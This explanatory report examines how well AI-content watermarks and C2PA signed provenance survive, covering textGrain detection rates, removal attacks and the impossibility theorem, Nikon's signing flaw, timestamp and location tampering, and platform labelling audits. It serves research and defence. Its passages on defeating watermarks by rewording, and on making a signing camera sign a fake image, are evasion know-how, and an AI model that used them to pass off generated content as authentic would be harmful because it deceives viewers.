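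An image watermark usually survives the same handling. In Nemecek and colleagues' test of Meta's Pixel Seal, even the worst picture matched on about 231 of the 256 bits after compression, a slight crop or a simulated screenshot, well above the 192 that their detector needed. Resizing should matter little, because Pixel Seal's decoder shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels before reading it. Cropping is harder to survive because it shifts the pattern relative to the frame's edges. The test covered only mild edits and one company's watermark, so the margin may not apply to SynthID.

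A picture that matches on 231 of 256 bits easily counts as AI-generated, but a tool can't use the payload to look up a stored manifest unless it includes enough spare bits to correct the 25 errors. Ordinary handling can therefore leave the watermark detectable but make the full record impossible to retrieve through it.

Text watermarks survive copying more easily, because pasting a passage keeps every word. They can survive a screenshot too, because an accurate transcription gives a detector the same tokens to test. The main risk in ordinary handling is that people quote only part of a text, which leaves the detector with fewer tokens.

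### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published detection figures for its text watermark, textGrain, when it announced the watermark on 5 October 2026. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the results for unedited passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. In psychology texts, the detector caught roughly 80% of marked 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Quoting half of a 400-token answer therefore raises the chance of a miss from 5% to roughly 20%. If the signal falls in proportion to the square root of the passage's length, as it does with green lists, the detector would miss more than half of 100-token quotations.

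Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. The eyewitness account of the flood is closer to the psychology texts, but at 200 tokens the detector would still miss about one in five such accounts, even unedited.

The 1% false-positive target would be too loose for a university that checks thousands of honest essays. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a stricter threshold that allows only 3 false positives in 100,000. If textGrain's scores roughly follow a bell curve, that threshold would cut its detection rate to about 20% at 200 tokens and 50% at 400.

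textGrain keeps the model's usual odds on average over keys, as Aaronson's scheme does, but it leaves more to chance. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, passes on an example from Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report. A model describing the weather is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average stays at 50%. With Aaronson's rule, the key and the preceding words would settle the choice completely. With textGrain, either word remains possible.

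OpenAI limits how much of the model's entropy the watermark may use. A 70–30 choice has 88% of the entropy of a 50–50 choice, so the watermark in Li's example uses 12%. A higher limit would give a stronger signal but less varied answers.

### Editing the picture

Whether a manifest survives editing depends on the program and hardly at all on the size of the edit. If someone repaints half the flood picture in a program that supports C2PA, the file will carry a new manifest with the old one inside it. If they trim one row of pixels in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the manifest disappears or no longer matches the image.

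The size of the edit matters for an image watermark. Even the faintest version of Pixel Seal that Souček and colleagues tested kept about 220 correct bits after their combination of edits, which would pass a threshold of 192. A watermark is less likely to survive an edit that replaces most of the picture. If someone cuts a generated train out of its background and pastes it into a real photograph, most of the pixels that the decoder reads never had a watermark.

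### Changing a quarter of the words

Text watermarks are much more fragile. 樊 reports what happened when OpenAI replaced words with synonyms in 400-token texts. Detection fell from 92% to 66% with a tenth of the words replaced, and to 17% with a quarter replaced. (The starting point is lower than the 95% for psychology, presumably because the editing test used other texts.)

The earlier green-list example helps explain such a steep fall. In the eyewitness account, 130 of the 200 tokens were green, 30 more than expected by chance. Suppose an editor changes a quarter of the tokens, scattered through the text. The detector tests each token against a green list that depends on the token before it, so a test still works only if both tokens are unchanged. The probability of that is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Each of the other tests has an even chance of coming out green. The surplus shrinks from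 30 to about 17, the typical chance fluctuation stays at about 7, and z drops from 4.2 to about 2.4. One unmarked text in 120 would score that high by chance, compared with one in 90,000 before the edit.

Many systems use more than one preceding token, which makes the secret rule harder for outsiders to work out but the watermark easier to disrupt. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range for green lists as three to five preceding tokens. The table shows what the same edit would do to the eyewitness account.

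| Preceding tokens used | Tests still intact | z after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.8 |

OpenAI's results also fit a rule that uses more than one preceding token. If detection starts at 92%, a rough bell-curve estimate for a rule that uses one preceding token predicts 76% detection after a tenth of the words are replaced and 41% after a quarter. For a rule that uses two, it predicts 65% and 23%, much closer to the measured 66% and 17%. The estimate assumes that every replaced word is one token and that all texts are equally easy to mark, so it can't establish how textGrain works.

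The location of the changes also matters. If the editor rewrites the last 50 tokens of the account and leaves the first 150 alone, z is still about 3.2. Scattering synonyms is close to the most damaging way to change a quarter of a watermarked text, and a person who rewrites only the ending would weaken the watermark less than one would expect from OpenAI's 17% figure.

Added text also weakens the signal. If someone places the 200-token account inside 800 tokens of their own writing, the surplus of 30 green tokens has to stand out from the chance variation of 1,000 tokens, and z falls to 1.9. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists heavy editing, cutting and mixing with other writing among the things that can weaken Claude's watermark. Translating the whole text does more damage because it replaces every token. Rijo writes that OpenAI's pattern mostly disappears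 when people translate or reword a text.

Low detection also makes positive results less reliable. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 texts of 400 tokens each, 100 of them marked. With no edits, the detector finds 92 of the marked texts and wrongly flags about 9 of the others. If people have replaced a quarter of the words in the marked texts, it finds 17 and still wrongly flags about 9. About a third of its flags are then wrong, although its false positive rate hasn't changed.

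### Whether textGrain's design is to blame

OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID's text watermark, but according to Rijo, OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026), a theoretical analysis, is less favourable. It calculates how much of a watermark people can overwrite before no detector could reliably find it.

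They consider texts of n tokens, where n is very large. The share of tokens that keep the watermark after editing is about n^(−p), so a larger p means heavier editing. The model's uncertainty, meaning the probability that it picks something other than the likeliest token, is about n^(−q), so a larger q means more predictable text. In the standard case, detection is possible in these conditions:

textGrain: p + q < 1/2

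Aaronson's scheme: 2p + q < 1

In a text of 10,000 tokens where the likeliest token has a probability of 90% at every step, the uncertainty is 10%, so q is 1/4. textGrain then needs p to be below 1/4, which means more than about 10% of the tokens must keep the watermark. Aaronson's scheme needs p to be below 3/8, or more than about 3% of the tokens. The theory ignores constant factors and describes the limit for very long texts, so these percentages show which method needs fewer watermarked tokens, but little about how many fewer it needs in a 400-token answer.

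Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that leaving some choices to chance doesn't have to cause this problem. They construct another scheme that uses up the same amount of entropy and remains detectable in a case where textGrain doesn't. They trace the difference to how textGrain divides its secret random values. They also propose a new detector that uses the same token scores as OpenAI's, but in theory its miss rate falls faster as the text gets longer. OpenAI might therefore be able to catch more edited text without changing how its models write, though the gain at ordinary lengths is unclear.

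### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to pass off the generated picture as a photograph can simply delete its manifest. Forging a mark is a separate problem.

Watermarks take more effort to remove than signed provenance, but people have removed them from both text and images. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) defeated three text watermarks, including Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green lists, and two image watermarks, including Stable Signature. Quality fell only slightly, as rated by an AI model. In August 2026, reporters for the online publication Indicator examined thirteen AI companies, found detectors for six of them, and fooled all but one of the detectors.

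Successful attacks on particular watermarks don't show that a better one would fail too. Zhang and colleagues' main result is a theorem meant to show this. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse, and weak if it only has to withstand a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of replaced words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the provider keeps both the key and the detector secret.

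The attack depends on three assumptions: the attacker can judge whether a new version answers the prompt as well as the original, the attacker can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a long enough series of these changes can lead from any good response to any other. After enough changes, the result no longer depends on the original response.

By the theorem, an efficient attacker can then produce a response that is at least as good as the original and that the detector doesn't flag. This is because a detector that rarely flags human writing must leave most good responses unflagged. Once a response has lost all connection with the watermarked original, it is as unrelated to the secret key as human writing is, so the detector flags it only at its false positive rate.

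In the simpler version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false positive rate, or 45% when that rate is 10%. The probability is halved because this version covers only originals of at least median quality. If the assumptions also hold for weaker originals, the probability approaches 1 − ε, or 99% for a detector with a false positive rate of 1%. A provider can't prevent the attack by tightening the threshold, because a lower false positive rate leaves even more good responses unflagged.

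### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, the number of changes needed to remove the mark grows with the time the series takes to lose its connection with the original, so removal could be too slow to be practical for a long text.

It also measures quality rather than meaning. A student hiding the use of AI needs only another essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different arguments. Someone who needs to keep the times and names in a specific account can change less. They could put those details in the prompt and count a version as good only if it includes them, but fewer versions would then qualify, and it may be harder to get from one to another.

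The assumptions can fail for prompts with a single correct answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. But such answers also lack the variation needed to embed a watermark, so this exception does little to help providers.

Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, which can keep AI output out of training data or make cheating less convenient. They may be enough when the stakes are low and the user makes little effort. The theorem doesn't apply to cryptographic records of where content came from. Zhang and colleagues argue that in many cases of disinformation, checking the source matters more than finding out whether AI was involved. This supports signing real photographs, since a deceiver gains nothing by removing a camera's signature.

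### How hard removal is in practice

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the theorem's two assumptions on 270 watermarked texts, using three schemes and prompts from education, journalism and creative writing. They found both assumptions doubtful. In 4,555 tests, AI judges could always tell which of two originals an altered text had come from, even after a long series of changes. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% against human ratings, so it sometimes approved damaged text or rejected good changes. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% of the time when human reviewers also had to agree that the text had kept its quality.

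This is good evidence that the theorem's generic method does not work easily, but weaker evidence that watermarks are robust. In these experiments, about a quarter of the texts kept recognisable traces of the original after the watermark had gone. The traces show that the series of changes had not run as far as the theorem requires, but an attacker who only wants to avoid detection doesn't need to go that far. The experiments also provide little evidence about methods designed for a particular watermark, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be more efficient than their own.

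The figures may also be out of date. The main judges and models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues predicted that general progress in AI would help attackers more than defenders, because a better model is also a better judge of quality. Even with better models, an attacker who can't use the detector won't know when the mark is gone. OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, which preserves that difficulty for attackers but leaves the stranger with no way to check the eyewitness account.

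Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* concludes that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most output from popular models, and that watermarks remain of limited use in high-stakes settings. That aim is reasonable for images, but for text, OpenAI's figures suggest that ordinary rewording can defeat the detector even when nobody is trying to evade it.

| Condition | Signed manifest | Image watermark | Text watermark |
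|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling | Survives file copying, but not screenshots; re-encoding removes or breaks it | Usually survives compression, resizing and small crops | Survives pasting, but is weaker in short quotations |
| Heavy editing | Survives only in programs that support C2PA | Often survives, depending on its strength and the edit | textGrain detection falls from 92% to 17% when a quarter of the words change |
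| Deliberate removal | Anyone can delete it | Researchers have removed it | Researchers have removed it, with success rates that vary widely |

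## What cameras that sign photographs have shown

The main danger with signing cameras, more than signature removal, is that someone gets one to sign a picture of something that never happened. Since camera makers began offering signing in 2023, a photographer has made one model sign an AI-generated image, and researchers have found weaknesses in both the standard and the tools that check signatures.

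### How signing at capture works

Suppose a news photographer reaches the flooded station with a Pixel 10, a Google phone that signs every JPEG its camera app takes. The phone's security chip generates private keys and stores them where other software can't read them. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google issues a certificate for each matching public key only after it verifies that the request comes from a genuine phone running an approved version of Android, that the camera app is the real one, and that the chip itself created the key. When the photographer takes a picture, the app hashes the JPEG, writes the manifest and has the chip sign it before she can edit or send the file.

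Each key signs only one picture, so nobody can link two of a photographer's pictures by comparing keys. The phone also adds a timestamp from an internal clock that the photographer can't change. The clock keeps time without a connection as long as the phone stays on, so even a picture taken offline gets a timestamp that remains valid after the picture's certificate expires.

The chip matters because anyone who copies a signing key can sign anything with it. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which broke Canon's and Nikon's authentication systems by extracting private keys from their cameras' firmware. Those systems predated C2PA, but a C2PA camera that kept its key in ordinary firmware would have the same weakness.

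A camera whose key is protected can still sign pixels that didn't come from its sensor. Jang points out that signing software can authenticate only the pixels it receives, and that in nearly all devices the link between the sensor and the processor has no encryption or authentication. If someone feeds fabricated data into that link, the camera will give it a valid signature. In Jang's proposed design, the sensor and the processor first confirm each other's identity and then encrypt everything that passes between them. A protected part of the processor then develops and signs the picture.

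Apple moved the first signature into the sensor with Reference Image, an opt-in mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. According to Apple (2026), the sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives it. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, adds that each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. Gregory worked on early authentication apps at the human rights group WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

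Raw sensor data need processing before anyone can view them as a picture. At the photographer's request, the phone sends the data to Apple's servers, which check the sensor's signature, apply the minimum processing and sign the result, called the Reference Image. The photographer also keeps an ordinary photo that she can edit. Anything she removes from it remains visible in the Reference Image, so a viewer with both can see what changed.

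Apple dates each picture with two timestamps. The phone collects one from Apple about every 15 minutes and requests another after the shot. If the last timestamp before the shot came at 14:05 and the next at 14:21, the photographer took the picture between those times. If she had no signal for two hours, the interval would include all of that time. The Pixel gives a single time, which is more precise but depends on the phone's clock being right.

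Reference Image doesn't use C2PA. Apple objects that C2PA systems attach their records after capture, and that viewers can't detect a compromise in the chain of edits. Viewers do have to trust every editing program in the chain, but late signing is a problem with existing products more than with the standard, since Jang's design protects the data from the sensor onwards and still produces a C2PA manifest.

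### From Leica to the iPhone

Leica built signing into the M11-P in 2023. According to The Phoblographer, Leica's dedicated chip gives every owner the feature, whereas Sony sells a licence for it and Nikon's users had to request a certificate. By December 2026, six large makers had released some form of signing. Fujifilm and Panasonic had backed the standard but not yet released a signing feature.

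| Maker | When signing arrived | Who could use it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leica | 2023, on the M11-P | Owners of several models |
| Sony | 2023, in trials with news organisations | News organisations, and individuals with a paid licence |
| Nikon | August 2025, on the Z6 III | Nobody, because Nikon had suspended the service |
| Google | 2025, on the Pixel 10 | Every owner, automatically |
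| Canon | May 2026, on the EOS R1 and R5 Mark II | News organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Apple | September 2026, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Owners who turn on Reference Image |

Sony, Nikon and Canon all aimed first at professional news work. Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, reports that Sony moved from field trials in 2023 to regular use in news reporting and at international sporting events. Nikon (2024) planned further testing before releasing its firmware to news agencies in mid-2025. According to a headline in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*, the news agency AFP validated a test of signed photos with a prototype Nikon camera. Canon (2026) sells a complete system that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history.

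Sony's move from trials to regular use is good evidence that news photographers can work with signing cameras. It doesn't show whether the signatures changed which pictures editors accepted or what readers believed.

On 2 December 2026 Sony opened its service to individuals who own one of ten compatible cameras. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* product page lists the signing licence at $24.99 a year. Photographers can then issue Camera Verify reports, web pages that show the results of Sony's checks. The licence and 30 reports a month together cost about $121 a year. Because each report has its own web address, a reader can open it even if a platform has discarded the photo's manifest. Signed video, which Sony added in March 2026, is still available only to news organisations.

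Google's reason for signing every picture is different. Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that when only AI content has a label, people wrongly assume that everything else was made without AI. Google therefore wants to divide media into items with verifiable proof of how they were made and items without it. Almost everything still falls into the second group. *C2PA content credentials*, from the news industry's standards body IPTC, reports that a crawl on 1 July 2026 found a manifest in only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%). Some of those 15 manifests may come from AI generators or editing programs, so the share with a camera signature could be even lower.

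### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon released its signing service on 27 August 2025 with firmware version 2.00 for the Z6 III. On 3 September, the photographer Adam Horshack reported a flaw that let him get round the protection (Nikon Rumors, *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, 2025). Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, and Nikon Rumors published the company's suspension notice on 5 September.

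Horshack's first test picture came from a camera that had no certificate. In the following weeks he had the Z6 III sign an AI-generated picture of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying an airliner, as described in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The camera signed the picture using a certificate that Nikon had issued, so he didn't need to steal a key.

The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next synchronised them with Nikon's online service. Shortly before 22 September, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would revoke every certificate issued since the launch and that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance. Photographers who had used the service honestly also lost their proof, because revoking a camera's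 certificate affects everything the camera signed with it.

Other designs make revocation more selective. Google could revoke the certificate for a single Pixel photograph, though its privacy protections would make it hard to find other pictures from the same phone. Apple can revoke all Reference Images from one sensor without learning who took them. Apple also keeps a running score of how physically plausible each sensor's output looks, so it may notice a compromised sensor even if nobody reports it.

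Revocation also works only if verification tools check for it, and most did not. PetaPixel reported that C2PA's software kit included code for the check but the available tools skipped it by default. When Horshack made a tool run the check, his signed images failed, as they should have. On 21 September he asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source verification tool, to turn the check on by default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

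In 2026, two conforming tools still gave conflicting results for the signed AI image, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid, while a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

The date of the revocation is uncertain. The same summary puts it in November 2025 and the tests "over six months later", but the summary is dated 23 April 2026, only about five months after November. PetaPixel's account implies that the revocation was already in effect in September, which would fit the six-month gap better. Nikon had not restored the service as of December 2026.

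A fault in one camera's firmware is weak evidence about the security of a Leica or a Pixel. The behaviour of the checking tools is more worrying, because it would have left viewers equally exposed to a fault in another maker's camera.

### What the 2026 security analysis found

The Nikon image was one example in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a wider study by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), with co-authors from the US National Security Agency and the forensics company Hacker Factor. They examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of checking tools and an early version of the conformance programme, and took test pictures with a Pixel 10. They analysed the specification using formal methods, building a mathematical model of the messages that the signer, the time-stamping authority and the checking tool exchange. They then looked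 for ways an attacker could leave the signer and the checking tool with different information.

In a talk in February 2026, the team reported that in the model, signers and checking tools reliably agree on a manifest's assertions but not on its timestamp. They said that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making changes to the assertions detectable. By April, however, the team concluded in its summary that C2PA fails to achieve any of its security goals.

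The harsher verdict rests largely on revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, so a conforming tool can accept a certificate after someone has stolen its key. The thief can then sign anything, and the tool's ability to detect later changes no longer helps. This is a serious criticism, because supporters of signing rely on revocation as the remedy when a signer or device can no longer be trusted. But the verdict is too sweeping, because tools will still detect altered assertions in files from a signer whose key is safe. Developers can also fix much of the problem by updating the checking tools, without replacing any cameras.

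A C2PA timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp, and the checking tool shows the new date without a warning. If the time-stamping authority is honest, the new date can only be later than the original. That could still help someone pass off a photo of last month's flood as today's, at least until the certificate expires. The UMBC team recommends putting a timestamp among the signed assertions. Apple signs both of its timestamps together with the sensor data, which should prevent this kind of swap.

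Location was even easier to change. The Pixel 10 Pro stores GPS coordinates in an exclusion range, a part of the file that the hash skips. The team edited the coordinates in a signed photograph, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming tool, displayed the false location without detecting the change. C2PA allows the exclusion so that people can delete a sensitive location later, but it also lets anyone substitute a false one. The team proposes handling deletions with additional signatures instead.

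Some credentials fail even when nobody attacks them. The team tested an image from a C2PA pilot run by the Arizona Secretary of State, whose office oversees elections. The image passed in January 2025, but a year later checking tools from the Content Authenticity Initiative and Adobe both rejected the same unchanged file. According to the summary, such failures are partly due to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts a year expires too soon. A trusted timestamp is supposed to solve this problem, but C2PA makes timestamps optional.

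The study also questions the value of a place on C2PA's list of conforming products. Certification depends largely on what companies report about their own products, and C2PA doesn't examine how the products work or read their source code. The programme sets no security requirements for checking tools, so two conforming tools could give opposite results for the pug.

This criticism is strongest for checking tools, since products that create manifests do have to protect their keys. But the Pixel's camera app had the location problem despite reaching the higher assurance level. The team found that the Pixel 10 complied with the specification even though its first software left important camera metadata out of the signed claim. A stricter certification process would not have caught the omission, because the specification permitted it.

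The researchers say C2PA and Google have adopted some of their suggestions, C2PA in version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, and Google in the Pixel 10 Pro. They say version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns. They still call C2PA a promising idea, and want it to require revocation checks, protect the whole file and submit certified products to independent security audits.

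### A signed photograph of a screen

A camera with none of these faults will still sign a photograph of a screen. Suppose someone displays the AI-generated flood on a good monitor and photographs it. The sensor accurately records the light from the monitor, and the camera signs the result. The manifest correctly identifies the camera that took the picture, but a viewer would be wrong to assume that the camera was in the station.

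Signing inside the sensor doesn't solve the problem of photographed screens. Apple guarantees only that a Reference Image shows what the sensor captured, even if that was a monitor. Developers raised this objection soon after Apple published its design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple runs a private AI model that scores whether the raw data look like the output of its sensors. Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether this analysis checks for photographed screens, as independent capture apps have done for some time.

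Sony's solution is to have the camera record depth data, which is how far away parts of the scene are, as it takes the picture. In the real station, the handrail might be one metre from the camera and the far wall 20 metres away. On a monitor, both are about half a metre away because they are on the same flat panel. Sony's service can use this difference to report that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject.

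Depth data can't always distinguish a real scene from a screen. Stout reports that Sony's system may not reach a result in some conditions. Some genuine photographs also have flat subjects. A close-up of the closure notice on the station wall would produce depth data much like those from a screen. An editor would have to treat the missing confirmation as normal for that picture but as a warning sign for a picture of the flooded stairs.

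A positive result shows only that the subject had depth. Someone could still flood a film set, or photograph a harmless burst pipe, and describe it as a disaster. Sony acknowledges that Camera Verify doesn't check whether claims about what a photo shows are true. The check does make deception harder, because the deceiver needs a physical scene to photograph rather than just a prompt.

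## What platforms do with the marks they receive

People usually see pictures on platforms, and each platform decides whether to look for marks, whether to keep them and whether to show a label. Most viewers may therefore learn nothing from a mark, even if the camera or AI provider applied it correctly.

### From upload to label

Suppose someone posts the AI-generated flood picture with its manifest and watermark intact. The platform receives the original file, so it can read the manifest and check the signature. It must do this before compressing the picture, because compression breaks the hard binding. After compression, the platform can sign a new manifest or discard the record. It also decides whether to label the post and where to put the label.

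| Stage | How a manifest can fail | How a watermark can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The provider doesn't add one | The provider doesn't add one |
| Before upload | An app or device drops it | Heavy editing weakens it |
| Reading | The platform doesn't read that kind of metadata | The platform has no detector for that watermark |
| Compression | The platform discards it or leaves it invalid | It usually survives |
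| Display | The platform shows no label, or puts it where few people look | The platform shows no label, or puts it where few people look |
| Download | The copy has no record unless the platform adds one | The next platform may have no detector |

Better reading software won't help if the mark never reaches the platform, nor will a more durable mark if it already arrives intact but viewers see no sign of it.

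In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found nine platforms that say they look for embedded signals, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Platforms can also label a post without finding a mark, because the creator disclosed the use of AI or a classifier flagged it. Pinterest, for example, uses classifiers for content with no obvious marker. A label on a test post is therefore only indirect evidence that the platform read the mark.

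### Three tests with marked files

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video in October 2025 with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file's Content Credentials identified it as AI-generated. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube added a notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. Viewers had to click to open the video's description to see it. None of the eight kept the credentials or let users see them.

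The mark was in the file, so the platforms were at fault. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. A single video can't show how often a platform labels AI content.

Indicator published a much larger audit the same month. Over three weeks, Indicator made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

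For its second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. The results depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload, which suggests some marks disappeared before the platform could read them.

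The tests behind these results differed too much to show a steady rise from one platform in eight to two-thirds of posts. The Post tested one video from one generator, while Indicator tested images and videos from several. The Post also counted a notice hidden in a description as a disclosure, and a stricter test would have given YouTube no credit. Each platform's score also depends on which generators the testers choose, because a platform may recognise everything from one company and nothing from another.

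Indicator's two audits are easier to compare with each other, and every platform except Instagram improved between them. But Google began adding C2PA metadata more consistently over the same period, so a platform could have labelled more of Google's images in March without changing its own software.

### Why a platform reads one generator and misses another

IPTC, which maintains the list of source types, examined the March results and found that labels from the three generators used nearly the same words but were stored differently. Meta put the source type in the Digital Source Type field of ordinary photo metadata. OpenAI and Google put it inside a C2PA manifest, but used different versions of the specification.

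| Platform | Meta's ordinary metadata | OpenAI's manifest | Google's manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Read, though not for every image | Not read | Not read |
| LinkedIn | Not read | Read | Read |
| Pinterest | Read | Read | Not read |

This explains how LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but failed in different ways. If a third of the test files came from each generator, a platform that recognised everything from two of them would label 67%. Pinterest could read a C2PA manifest, but its software didn't handle the more complex assertions in Google's version. Pinterest would have labelled the flood picture if its maker had used OpenAI's tools but not if they had used Google's, though both files had a correct record.

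IPTC recommends that generators store the source type in both the signed manifest and ordinary metadata. This takes little effort and would have helped on all three platforms, but ordinary metadata has no signature, so anyone can change the field without leaving evidence. A platform that relies on it gives up the main advantage of signed provenance.

Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. LinkedIn's results support him, since LinkedIn recognised everything from the two companies that used manifests. Pinterest's results suggest that platforms also have to keep updating their implementations as the specification changes.

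Some platforms read the manifest but show users nothing. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. An outside tester can't distinguish this from a failure to read the data, because the post looks the same either way.

### A test after the EU rules took effect

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's marking rules began to apply. They asked ten AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool could make both, so they had 17 files, 15 of them with machine-readable marks. They posted all 17 from new accounts on Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the eight videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

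| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The change on Instagram is too large for the choice of generators alone to explain. Instagram labelled all 11 files that had verifiable Content Credentials, including those from Google and OpenAI, so it has probably started reading C2PA data since March. The changes on TikTok and YouTube are less informative, because a handful of files from another generator could have moved either score by 20 points.

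The detailed results also show that the platforms were at fault for 18 of the 23 uploads they failed to label, because those files had a machine-readable mark when they left the testers' computer. The other five came from Luma, the only tool whose files had no such mark. TikTok, which says it reads C2PA metadata, labelled the files from Google's Gemini but missed both files from OpenAI. YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI and Grok, which had verifiable credentials, but labelled the one from Luma, which had only a visible watermark. YouTube's own detection system may have caught the Luma video.

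Kling, another of the tools, put metadata named "AIGC" in its files instead of using C2PA or IPTC's field. Only one of its seven uploads got a label.

Before deleting the posts, the team downloaded the files that the platforms allowed them to and checked them again. Most of the original marks were gone, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still find theirs. This is evidence that SynthID watermarks survive real platforms as well as simulated edits, although only four of the 17 files had one. None of the four platforms lists SynthID among the marks it looks for. The stranger could therefore save the flood picture from an unlabelled post, run it through Google's public detector and find the watermark that the platform hadn't reported.

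Fresh files from well-known tools are an easy test. Rijsbosch and colleagues instead collected 10,722 public posts from ordinary feeds, using keywords about public risks, such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and others about AI. In the 500 posts they examined by hand, the public-risk keywords had turned up 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Of these, 14 (33%) had an AI label. With so few posts, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers also counted only content with clear visual signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

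The lower rate in ordinary feeds is consistent with people who post deepfakes about war or politics choosing tools without marks or removing the marks first. It doesn't prove this, because nobody knows which marks the files had when they reached the platform. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements that has the same problem. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, ran the study and used its own detector to identify the AI files. The study therefore reveals little about whether Meta missed marks.

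A platform may also decide that a label is needed and then apply it inconsistently. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, considered a probably manipulated recording of two Iraqi Kurdish politicians discussing how to rig an election. Euronews (2025) reports that the board called Meta's failure to label every copy of the same manipulated media "incoherent and unjustifiable".

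### When a real photograph gets an AI label

Labels can also mislead when the platform does read the mark. In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" if their files contained standard AI signals, and photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs. One of them, Peter Yan, had used a generative tool to remove a rubbish bin from a picture of Mount Fuji.

PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reports that Instagram labelled a photograph "Made with AI" after the site's staff used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a tiny speck from it. When they removed the speck with any of three older tools, the picture looked the same but got no label. They could also avoid the label by pasting the AI-edited picture into a blank document and saving it again.

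Meta's label therefore depended on which tool had been used on the file, and very little on how much of the picture had changed. Meta didn't explain exactly which signals it read, but the mark in the file may have been accurate. A label based on C2PA's separate source type for AI-edited photographs could also have been accurate.

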